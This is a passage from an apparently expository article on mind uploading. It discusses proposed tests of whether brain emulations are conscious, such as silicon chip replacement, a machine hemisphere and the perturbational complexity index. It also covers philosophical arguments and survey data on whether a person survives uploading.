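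Chalmers used much the same procedure as a thought experiment, but Schneider wants someone to carry it out. She thinks chips will never match neurons exactly at the smallest scale, so nobody can predict the result by assuming that they do. She takes the possibility of a loss of consciousness seriously because people do many complicated things, such as driving, without much awareness, and a chip might do all its work that way.

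Schneider would trust the word of someone who had just had one small part of their brain replaced with silicon, but not of someone whose brain was entirely silicon. Her reason is that intelligence and consciousness probably depend on many parts working together, so losing one part would not eliminate them.

Udell and Schwitzgebel raise the objection that Schwitzgebel later made to the fading qualia argument. A chip that works properly sends the usual signals to the rest of the brain, so the person will report no loss even if there has been one. Udell and Schwitzgebel call this an audience problem, because people who expect silicon to support experience don't need the test and people who doubt it have no good reason to believe the result.

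If the chip works badly, the person may well notice a loss. That wouldn't show that silicon can't support experience, just as a loss after a stroke doesn't show that neurons can't. Schneider accepts that a single failure might be the engineers' fault, and that only a long record of failures would count against silicon. But even a long record might mean only that engineers can't make chips that do what neurons do, as Cao suspects, and not that chips can do what neurons do without feeling anything.

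Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest a more modest use for the test. A program might behave like a person but have a very different internal organization, such as one where signals only travel forwards, and this would be hard to detect from outside. In a gradual replacement, each chip has to work with the living tissue around it, so a serious difference in organization would be more likely to cause noticeable problems. The test could therefore help show that a copy has the right organization, which matters to functionalists and supporters of integrated information theory.

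### Connecting a machine to half a brain

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe wants to replace one of a person's cerebral hemispheres with a machine. According to his laboratory's page at the University of Tokyo, if the person then sees the part of the visual field that only the machine receives, we must conclude that the machine has visual consciousness.

The idea comes from research on split-brain patients. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite side of the visual field, and the two communicate mainly through a bundle of fibres called the corpus callosum. Surgeons have sometimes cut this bundle to treat severe epilepsy. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* describes an experiment by Roger Sperry in which a patient looked straight ahead while the word "key" flashed on her left and "ring" on her right. The words appeared for a tenth of a second, too briefly for her to move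 her eyes. When asked what she had seen, she said "ring", because the left hemisphere, which usually controls speech, had received only that word. On the traditional account, such patients can still respond to things on their left with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls.

Sperry concluded that each hemisphere had its own stream of consciousness. Watanabe infers that either hemisphere can produce visual experience by itself, and that in an intact brain the fibres between them join the two halves into one view. A machine replacing one hemisphere would therefore have to produce its own half of that view.

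To build the link, surgeons would cut the corpus callosum and two smaller bundles and insert a thin sheet with electrodes on both sides. A coating of biological tissue would encourage the cut fibres to grow back onto the sheet. The machine would be a simulated network of spiking neurons, based on the wiring of a dead person's brain and then trained. In a 2022 interview for Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness*, Watanabe said the hardware might be ready in a decade or so, and that getting the network to behave like a mammal's brain would be harder. So far the project is theoretical.

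One objection is that the living hemisphere might produce the entire experience from information the machine sends it. If a camera sent signals to a blind person's visual cortex and the person saw spots of light, this would not show that the camera could see. In *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, Watanabe (2014) answers that his link would imitate the natural connections between hemispheres, which he thinks carry too little visual information for one hemisphere to reconstruct what the other sees. If the person saw the machine's side in fine detail, the detail would then have to come from experience in the machine.

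The trouble is that the person has to tell us about the detail. Let X be the object in front of the machine, S the signals that cross to the living hemisphere, and R what that hemisphere makes the person say. If the living hemisphere has no other source of information about the object, then

I(X; R) ≤ I(X; S)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the object is one of eight equally likely letters. Identifying it takes 3 bits of information, since 2³ = 8. If the signals carry only 1 bit about the letter, the person's words can't carry more than 1 bit either. They might reliably say whether it came from the first four letters or the last four, but beyond that they would be guessing.

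This is true whether or not the machine is conscious. If the person names the letter correctly every time, the link must have carried enough information for an unconscious machine to produce the same answer. They might add that they see the letter in perfect detail, but saying so takes very little information, and they could be mistaken. To prove it, they would have to describe the details, and the information for those descriptions would have to cross the link. The machine could use the left hand to answer for itself, but that would be no better evidence than an emulation's own report.

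Watanabe is aware of the problem. He says that if the machine is conscious, two objects should sometimes look different to the person even though nothing sent across the link distinguishes them. He admits that this would violate the known laws of physics, but thinks it probably happens in ordinary brains. To explain how, he proposes that consciousness consists of chaotic fluctuations in neural activity. Any local change spreads through them to the whole system, but nobody could trace the effects back to their cause without knowing every neuron's starting state with infinite precision. He concludes that what crosses between the hemispheres is not information "in the normal sense".

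This doesn't solve the problem, because signals can carry information in the mathematical sense even if an experimenter can't read it. If different objects reliably lead to different reports, the signals carry information about the objects, however chaotic they look.

In *Creating Conscious Machines* (2024), Watanabe describes the test as connecting the machine to our own brains and "seeing for ourselves". But introspection doesn't reveal which hemisphere produces an experience, so even someone who took the test and felt certain that they saw both sides could not tell whether the machine was contributing any of the experience.

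The split-brain research is also disputed. According to Discover Magazine, Yair Pinto and colleagues studied two patients and concluded that neither showed evidence of split consciousness. If they are right, the corpus callosum does not join two streams of consciousness, so seeing a single visual field through an artificial corpus callosum would not show that a second stream had joined the first.

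### Measuring the response to a magnetic pulse

Doctors sometimes have to judge whether a patient who cannot speak or move is conscious. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index, which does not require the patient's cooperation. The index is a more exact version of the pulse test that supporters of integrated information theory cite.

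A doctor holds a coil against a patient's head and passes a current of about 5,000 amperes through it for a few hundred microseconds. The changing magnetic field produces an electric field in the cortex below, which makes neurons fire. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response. As Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, researchers typically average the responses to more than a hundred pulses to get a clear signal.

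A computer then estimates which parts of the cortex responded at each moment and writes the result as a grid of ones and zeros. The index depends on how much a standard algorithm can compress the grid. If only the area under the coil responds, the grid is nearly all zeros and compresses well. If the whole cortex responds in the same way, the grid also compresses well because its rows are alike. A high score requires a response that is both widespread and varied.

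Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, first tested 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. Some were awake, some unconscious, and some having experiences while disconnected from their surroundings, as in dreams. One cutoff score on the index separated the conscious cases from the unconscious ones without error. The researchers chose the cutoff using the same data, so we would expect it to do well on them. Patients whose data they had not used to set the cutoff were a harder test.

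Casarotto and colleagues applied the cutoff to patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight or inconsistent signs of awareness, and to patients in a vegetative state, who show none. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* later repeated the test in a separate group.

| Patients scoring above the cutoff | Casarotto and colleagues | Later study |
|---|---|---|
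| Minimally conscious | 36 of 38 (95%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Vegetative or unresponsive | 9 of 43 (21%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

The results for minimally conscious patients are impressive. High scores among the other patients are harder to interpret, because they might indicate hidden consciousness or errors in the test, and nobody can ask the patients. Still, these patients have human brains, like the people on whom the researchers calibrated the test, so doctors have good reason to take a high score seriously.

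An accurate emulation would respond to a simulated pulse in the same way as the original brain, so it would get the same score. A low score would therefore suggest that the emulation was inaccurate, but a high score would not show that it felt anything.

Much cruder models already get realistic scores. *COALIA* (Bensaid, Modolo and colleagues, 2019) simulated a human brain as 66 regions of cortex and a thalamus, using equations for the average activity of each rather than for individual neurons, and then simulated the magnetic pulse.

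| State | Score from the model | Score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Asleep | 0.19 | 0.23 |

On an ordinary computer, the program took 72 seconds to simulate a minute of brain activity. Bensaid and colleagues built it to study the mechanisms of waking and sleep, and did not suggest that it had experiences. In *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (2025), Sacha, Tesler and colleagues made a similar model of 68 regions and imitated anaesthetics by changing how long its synaptic currents lasted. Across 60 runs in each condition, simulated wakefulness scored higher than simulated sleep or anaesthesia. If a high score were enough for consciousness in any system, these programs would be conscious. Because such simple models can score highly, a high score is also only weak evidence that an emulation is accurate.

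Integrated information theory inspired the index, but the theory's supporters would say that researchers testing an emulation should disturb the computer's chips instead of the simulated neurons. Researchers could record and compress the chips' response, but they wouldn't know which score to count as a pass, because the existing cutoff comes from human brains.

### Prostheses and lab-grown tissue

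Some people already have electronic devices connected to their nervous systems, such as cochlear implants, which stimulate the nerve that carries sound signals to the brain. *Which Consciousness Can Be Artificialized?* (2025) cites several experiments in which researchers stimulated the visual cortex electrically, including one that produced visual percepts with an array of 96 tiny electrodes. In all these cases, the electronics supply signals and living neurons process them. This evidence shows that artificial signals can cause experiences in a brain, but not that an artificial device can have experiences or contribute to them.

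A more relevant prosthesis would replace damaged tissue in the cortex, taking in signals from the surrounding neurons and sending back what the lost tissue would have sent. Even partial success would reveal a good deal about how much a replacement has to copy. If the device's electrical signals were correct but the patient still had trouble seeing, the rest of the brain must have been missing something else that the old tissue provided, such as nitric oxide or an electric field. Builders of emulations would then know they had to include it.

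The patient might also recover some visual abilities without seeming to recover experience. Neuroscience News describes a paper whose senior author, Hakwan Lau, recommends studying conditions that separate awareness from perception and behaviour, such as blindsight, in which patients can point to objects that they say they can't see. If patients with an artificial visual cortex could catch a ball but insisted that they saw nothing, biological naturalists might conclude that silicon can process visual signals but can't support visual experience. But patients with damaged living brains say similar things. The denial would also mean that the parts of the brain responsible for speech weren't receiving their usual signals, so engineers could look for a malfunction. Once they repaired it, the patient would report seeing, and biological naturalists could doubt that report as before.

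The neuroscientist Jean Hébert has proposed replacing an ageing brain bit by bit with young tissue grown in a laboratory. This resembles gradual uploading, but the replacement is made of living neurons, so it would not test whether silicon can support consciousness. The new tissue would be the same kind of material as the old but would at first lack its detailed connections, whereas a chip is supposed to preserve the organization and change the material. Success would show that a person's experience doesn't depend on keeping the same cells, which few biological naturalists would deny.

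### Can any test do without a theory?

These tests have difficulty with a perfect emulation because functionalists and biological naturalists expect the same results. Researchers can measure what the emulation does, how its program is organized, and how its hardware is built. If the copying worked, they already know that its behaviour and the organization of its program match the brain's, and that its hardware is what the engineers installed. Both sides accept these facts, so researchers need a theory of which ones matter for consciousness.

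In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues suggest developing theories and tests together. Researchers would begin with people who can report their experiences and check several tests against one another. They would then apply the tests that agreed with one another to less certain cases, starting with groups such as unresponsive patients and infants and later including animals and machines. They would use the results to improve both the tests and the theories. Bayne and colleagues compare this to the history of the thermometer, which people first judged by their own sense of hot and cold and later used to correct that sense.

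This is probably the best approach available for patients and infants, but it is harder to apply to emulations. The method starts with familiar cases and extends to less similar ones, and Bayne and colleagues leave open how to measure similarity. An emulated adult brain is organized more like ours than a baby's brain is, but its material is less like ours than an octopus's is. Which measure we should use depends on whether organization or material matters for consciousness, which is what we were using the test to find out.

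Agreement between tests would also mean less. Suppose each of three tests wrongly passes an unconscious patient 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are wrong about the same patient is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. For an emulation the errors would not be independent. It would pass every test of behaviour or brain activity for the same reason, that its builders had copied the brain, so after the first test the others would add very little. In Daily Nous' *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, Schneider recommends using a toolkit of tests, including some based on integrated information theory. Those might disagree with the others about an emulation, but we would need to know whether the theory was true before we could decide which to believe.

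In one of Schneider's tests, researchers keep an AI system away from the internet and from human discussions of the mind, then ask it questions such as whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. If it readily understands ideas like life after death, Schneider takes this as a sign that it knows about experience first-hand. An emulated adult couldn't take the test, because it would remember what the original person had heard about such ideas. Researchers might emulate a newborn's brain and raise it without exposure to them, but an accurate emulation would then say whatever a real child raised that way would say, whether or not it was conscious.

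Experiments can do more to refute particular theories. The table lists three results, each of which would be a serious problem for one of the views discussed so far.

| Possible result | View it would count against | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips take over a brain region's work and nothing the patient does changes | Only something very like a neuron can do a neuron's job | Whether the chips support any experience |
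| A program reproduces everything a brain does | Brains do something that no program can, as Penrose believes | Whether the program has experiences |
| An animal with an artificial link between its hemispheres can compare pictures on its left and right even when the link removes the chaotic fluctuations | The fluctuations unite the two halves of vision, as Watanabe believes | Whether anything other than living tissue can see |

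Watanabe proposed the animal experiment as a first step that needs no artificial hemisphere. If the animal could compare the pictures when the link was full but not when it was filtered, he would count that as strong support for his hypothesis. This result would show that the fluctuations carry something the task requires, but not that they are consciousness.

Refuting theories in this way could take a long time. Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 that researchers take seriously, and say the number seems to be growing. Many of them come in two versions, one that applies to any material and one that requires living tissue. Experiments on living people can't show which version is right.

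## If the emulation is conscious, has the original person's consciousness been preserved?

Suppose an emulation is conscious and its experiences are just like those the original person would have had. Uploading has then preserved the person's consciousness in one sense, because experiences of the same kind continue. But people who hope to live on as uploads usually also want to be the ones having those experiences.

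Chalmers illustrates the difference with an imaginary twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organization as Chalmers, and therefore the same kind of conscious states. But if someone kills Chalmers, he dies, even though the twin lives on. Two beings can therefore have the same organization without being the same person. So even if organizational invariance is true, an upload might be a new person who begins to exist when the original dies.

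### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers gives an argument for this pessimistic view. Suppose a scanner uploads Dave without harming his brain. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave, who has the original brain and body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. It seems natural for BioDave to keep Dave's possessions and friends, because BioDave is Dave. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
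2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

We can see why the second premise is plausible by imagining a scanner that is meant to destroy the brain as it scans, but does so a minute late. For that minute, BioDave lies under the scanner, unaware of anything DigiDave sees or feels. Telling him that he is already safe inside the computer would hardly comfort him. And it is hard to see how destroying his brain a minute later could turn DigiDave into Dave.

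Optimists about uploading have to reject one of the premises. Supporters of a closest-continuer theory reject the second. They think a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, if the relation is close enough. BioDave is the closest while he exists, but once he is gone, DigiDave is. Whether DigiDave is Dave then depends on what happens to a different body, perhaps in a different city, which many people find hard to accept.

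One could also reject the first premise and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave. If both are Dave, they are the same person, even though one might have a headache while the other feels fine.

### Does it matter who is who?

Chalmers thinks optimists do best to treat nondestructive uploading as a case of fission, in which one person divides into two. The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Surgeons separate the two halves of someone's brain and put each half into a new body, and both of the resulting people have much of the original's memory and personality. They can't both be the original, because they are different people, and there is no good reason to say that one is and the other isn't. Parfit concluded that the original is identical to neither, but has a special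 relation to both, and that this relation is what matters in survival. On this view, Dave can have that relation to both BioDave and DigiDave, and if BioDave then dies, Dave still has what matters in survival through DigiDave.

Watanabe's proposed method of uploading would be a real case of fission. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* describes a version in which surgeons connect each half of a patient's brain to an artificial hemisphere, then later join the two artificial hemispheres. This could leave three conscious beings, one in each half of the brain and one in the machine. If all three were the same person as the patient, they would be the same person as one another, and one could not die while the others lived. The article compares this split to an early embryo dividing into identical twins. It concludes that on some philosophical views what matters would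 persist, provided the patient's consciousness continued and the new beings shared the patient's memories and preferences.

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a person to a play. Someone might prefer a complete copy of a lost Shakespeare play to a manuscript in Shakespeare's own hand that lacks the last two pages. In Walker's thought experiment, you will have a massive stroke tonight that will destroy many of your memories and impair your intelligence. Aliens offer to make a healthy replica of you, but only one of you can live. Walker stipulates that you are choosing selfishly and would rather live with the damage than die. Most people Walker asked still preferred the replica to survive.

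This suggests that people care a great deal about their memories and personality continuing. But most of the students and friends Walker asked were unwilling to step into a teletransporter, which would preserve those things just as well. Walker suggests they feared the unknown, but they may have thought the teletransporter would kill them. It is hard to base a theory of survival on preferences that change so much with the example.

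Parfit's view explains why there seems to be no right answer about who Dave is after a division, but accepting it means giving up a natural belief about experience. Someone who expects an upload to be in pain tomorrow wants to know whether they themselves will feel the pain. They could not find out by studying the upload's organization, yet it is hard to believe that the question is unimportant or has no answer.

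### Replacing Dave one percent at a time

Chalmers also gives an argument for optimism. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits each month for 100 months, and he stays conscious throughout, as the gradual replacement argument implies. Call the person after n months Daveₙ.

1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

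The second premise is hard to deny, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c. A pessimist therefore has to deny that Dave survives every step. Since surgeons could replace one neuron at a time, this seems to mean that replacing a single neuron can kill someone. In that case, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing people without anyone noticing. A pessimist could instead say that survival comes in degrees and that the procedure kills Dave gradually. But the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, so the pessimist would have to explain why this isn't gradually killing everyone.

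Chalmers adds that if Dave is awake during the whole procedure, he has a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end, which Chalmers considers an extremely strong reason to think that Dave survives. Wiley, in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, points to medical cases that should break the stream and argues that identity does not depend on it. General anaesthesia may be an example, since few people think that a new person wakes up after an operation. Such cases show that a person can survive without an unbroken stream, but they don't count against Chalmers's claim that an unbroken stream is enough for survival.

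Next, Chalmers imagines speeding up the procedure. If Dave can survive it over years, it is hard to see why he could not survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. The limit is replacing his whole brain at once. If Dave survives that too, instant destructive uploading is a form of survival, which contradicts the conclusion of the BioDave argument.

Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship replaced plank by plank is arguably still the same ship, whereas a duplicate built from scratch is a new one. But he suspects that the question about the ship is partly about how we use words, and that the one about a person is deeper. He is inclined to be optimistic about destructive uploading but would hesitate to undergo it. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading.

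### What different theories of identity imply

Which premises someone rejects usually depends on what they think a person is. On biological theories, a person survives only if the living organism, or its brain, survives. Psychological theories instead require the right kind of continuity in memories and other mental states, but they differ on what has to cause it. The table assumes that the upload is conscious and that gradual replacement takes place inside a living body.

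| What survival requires | Destructive scanning and copying | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The same living organism | Death | Survival, while the rest of the body lives |
| The same biological brain | Death | Death by the end |
| Psychological continuity with any cause | Survival | Survival |
| Psychological continuity supported by the same hardware | Death | Survival, if the changing brain remains one object |
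| Being the closest continuer | Survival | Survival |

If a person is an organism, they survive gradual replacement much as they would survive getting an artificial heart. But if surgeons later moved the silicon brain into a robot, the person would stay with the body, so the survival in the top row is not what people who want to be uploaded are hoping for.

### Does the speed of replacement matter?

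Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends the view that people could survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, had argued that this combination makes no sense. Surgeons who replaced 1,000 neurons per second would need about 1,000 days to replace a whole brain, but they could work at any faster speed, up to replacing the whole brain at once. Wiley and Koene think there is no particular speed at which the procedure would become fatal. They then compare instant replacement with using a scan to build the same silicon brain somewhere else. These differ mainly in how far the new brain is from the old one, and no particular distance seems fatal either. Wiley and Koene conclude that people survive both gradual replacement and scanning and copying, or neither.

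Weber replies that the causes of the brain's later states matter, not speed in itself. A tree that replaces its cells over many years remains the same tree because its condition at each moment results mostly from parts that already belonged to it. Philosophers call this immanent causation. If all the cells were replaced at once, the result would be a new tree. A new part has to work with the others for a while before it counts as one of the old parts.

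Weber gives an example with an object that has 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If r parts change per unit of time, then once the process is under way, the proportion of old parts is

(100 − 3r) / 100

This is 97 percent if one part changes at a time, 85 percent if five do, 70 percent if ten do, and zero if all the parts change at once. On Weber's view, gradual replacement turns a single brain from tissue into silicon, whereas a brain built from a scan is a new object. If a person's survival depends on the same hardware continuing to support their mental life, they survive only the gradual procedure.

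This answers the charge that preferring gradual replacement is irrational, but whether the person survives depends on how long a new part takes to become an old one. Suppose surgeons replace a brain with chips over 30 days. If a chip becomes an old part after one day, only about 3 percent of the brain is new at any time, and the person survives. If it takes a year, none of the chips has become an old part by the last day, and the person has died. Weber does not say how anyone could find out how long it takes.

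Weber also accepts that at some speeds it may be indeterminate whether the person survives. Weber thinks this seems impossible to many people because they imagine their own future from the inside, and nobody can imagine having a borderline case of an experience, though something can be possible even if nobody can imagine it.

Susan Schneider, who proposed the chip test, and the philosopher Joseph Corabi think that people probably wouldn't survive either procedure. They argue that there is considerable reason for pessimism about instant destructive uploading, and that gradual uploading raises exactly the same issues. The similarity is clearest when a computer outside the head takes over each neuron's work, which could be described as scanning, copying and destroying a brain one neuron at a time. Weber could answer that each copy joins a working brain in which nearly everything else is unchanged.

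Corabi and Schneider agree with Wiley and Koene that people survive either both procedures or neither, but Wiley and Koene are optimistic that people survive both. Even if the procedures are alike, we need a theory of what a person is to know whether people survive them, and philosophers disagree about what a person is as much as they do about consciousness.

### What do "death" answers mean?

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked academic philosophers about both uploading and teletransportation. Of the 7,685 invited, 1,785 completed the survey. The uploading question, as worded in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" The organizers put it to a random sixth of participants and made it optional for the rest. About 1,020 people answered it in total, and about 1,580 answered the question about a teletransporter that uses new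 matter. The figures include people who only leaned towards an answer.

| Procedure | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

A philosopher could have answered "death" because they thought the emulation would feel nothing, or because they thought it would be conscious but would be somebody else. They could also have had milder doubts about both. For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the emulation would be conscious, and a 0.7 probability that it would be the same person if it were. The probability of survival is then

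0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

so they should lean slightly towards "death", even though they expect the emulation to be conscious.

The teletransporter question helps to separate these doubts, because the teletransporter produces a living duplicate that nearly everyone would expect to be conscious. "Death" answers therefore mostly reflect views about identity. Chalmers reports that in an earlier survey, from 2009, 67 percent of those who favoured a psychological theory of identity chose survival and 22 percent chose death. Among those who favoured a biological theory, 12 percent chose survival and 70 percent chose death.

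In 2020, philosophers answered "death" 14 percentage points more often for uploading than for teletransportation. Doubts about whether a computer could be conscious may explain much of this difference, but some philosophers may think that a change of material ends a person's life even if the upload is conscious. Philosophers who thought people could survive uploading were more likely to hold a psychological theory of identity and to think that AI systems could be conscious (both correlations were 0.36). Doubts about consciousness and about identity therefore probably both contributed to the "death" answers, but we can't tell from the survey how much each did. "Other" answers are ambiguous too. One philosopher answered publicly, on PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses*, that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is impossible.

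People who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible future revival are more optimistic. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed them between April and June 2025, and 22 of the 46 people invited responded. They were asked whether the best possible whole brain emulation would count as revival and allow "continuity of experience".

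| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully yes | 13 (59%) |
| Leaning towards yes | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Leaning towards no | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully no | 4 (18%) |

This is a very small sample of people with a professional interest in revival, so it is weak evidence of expert opinion in general. The question also combined consciousness with identity, so a "no" could mean either that the emulation would have no experiences or that its experiences would belong to someone else. Participants were imagining an ideal emulation, perhaps on brain-like hardware, whereas the philosophers were given only a few words of description.

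One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would still be enthusiastic, whereas an emulation of a doubter might be distressed to learn that it was an emulation. An upload's testimony is therefore no better evidence that the original person survived than that the upload is conscious, because an accurate emulation of Dave would say it was Dave even if Dave had died in the scanner.
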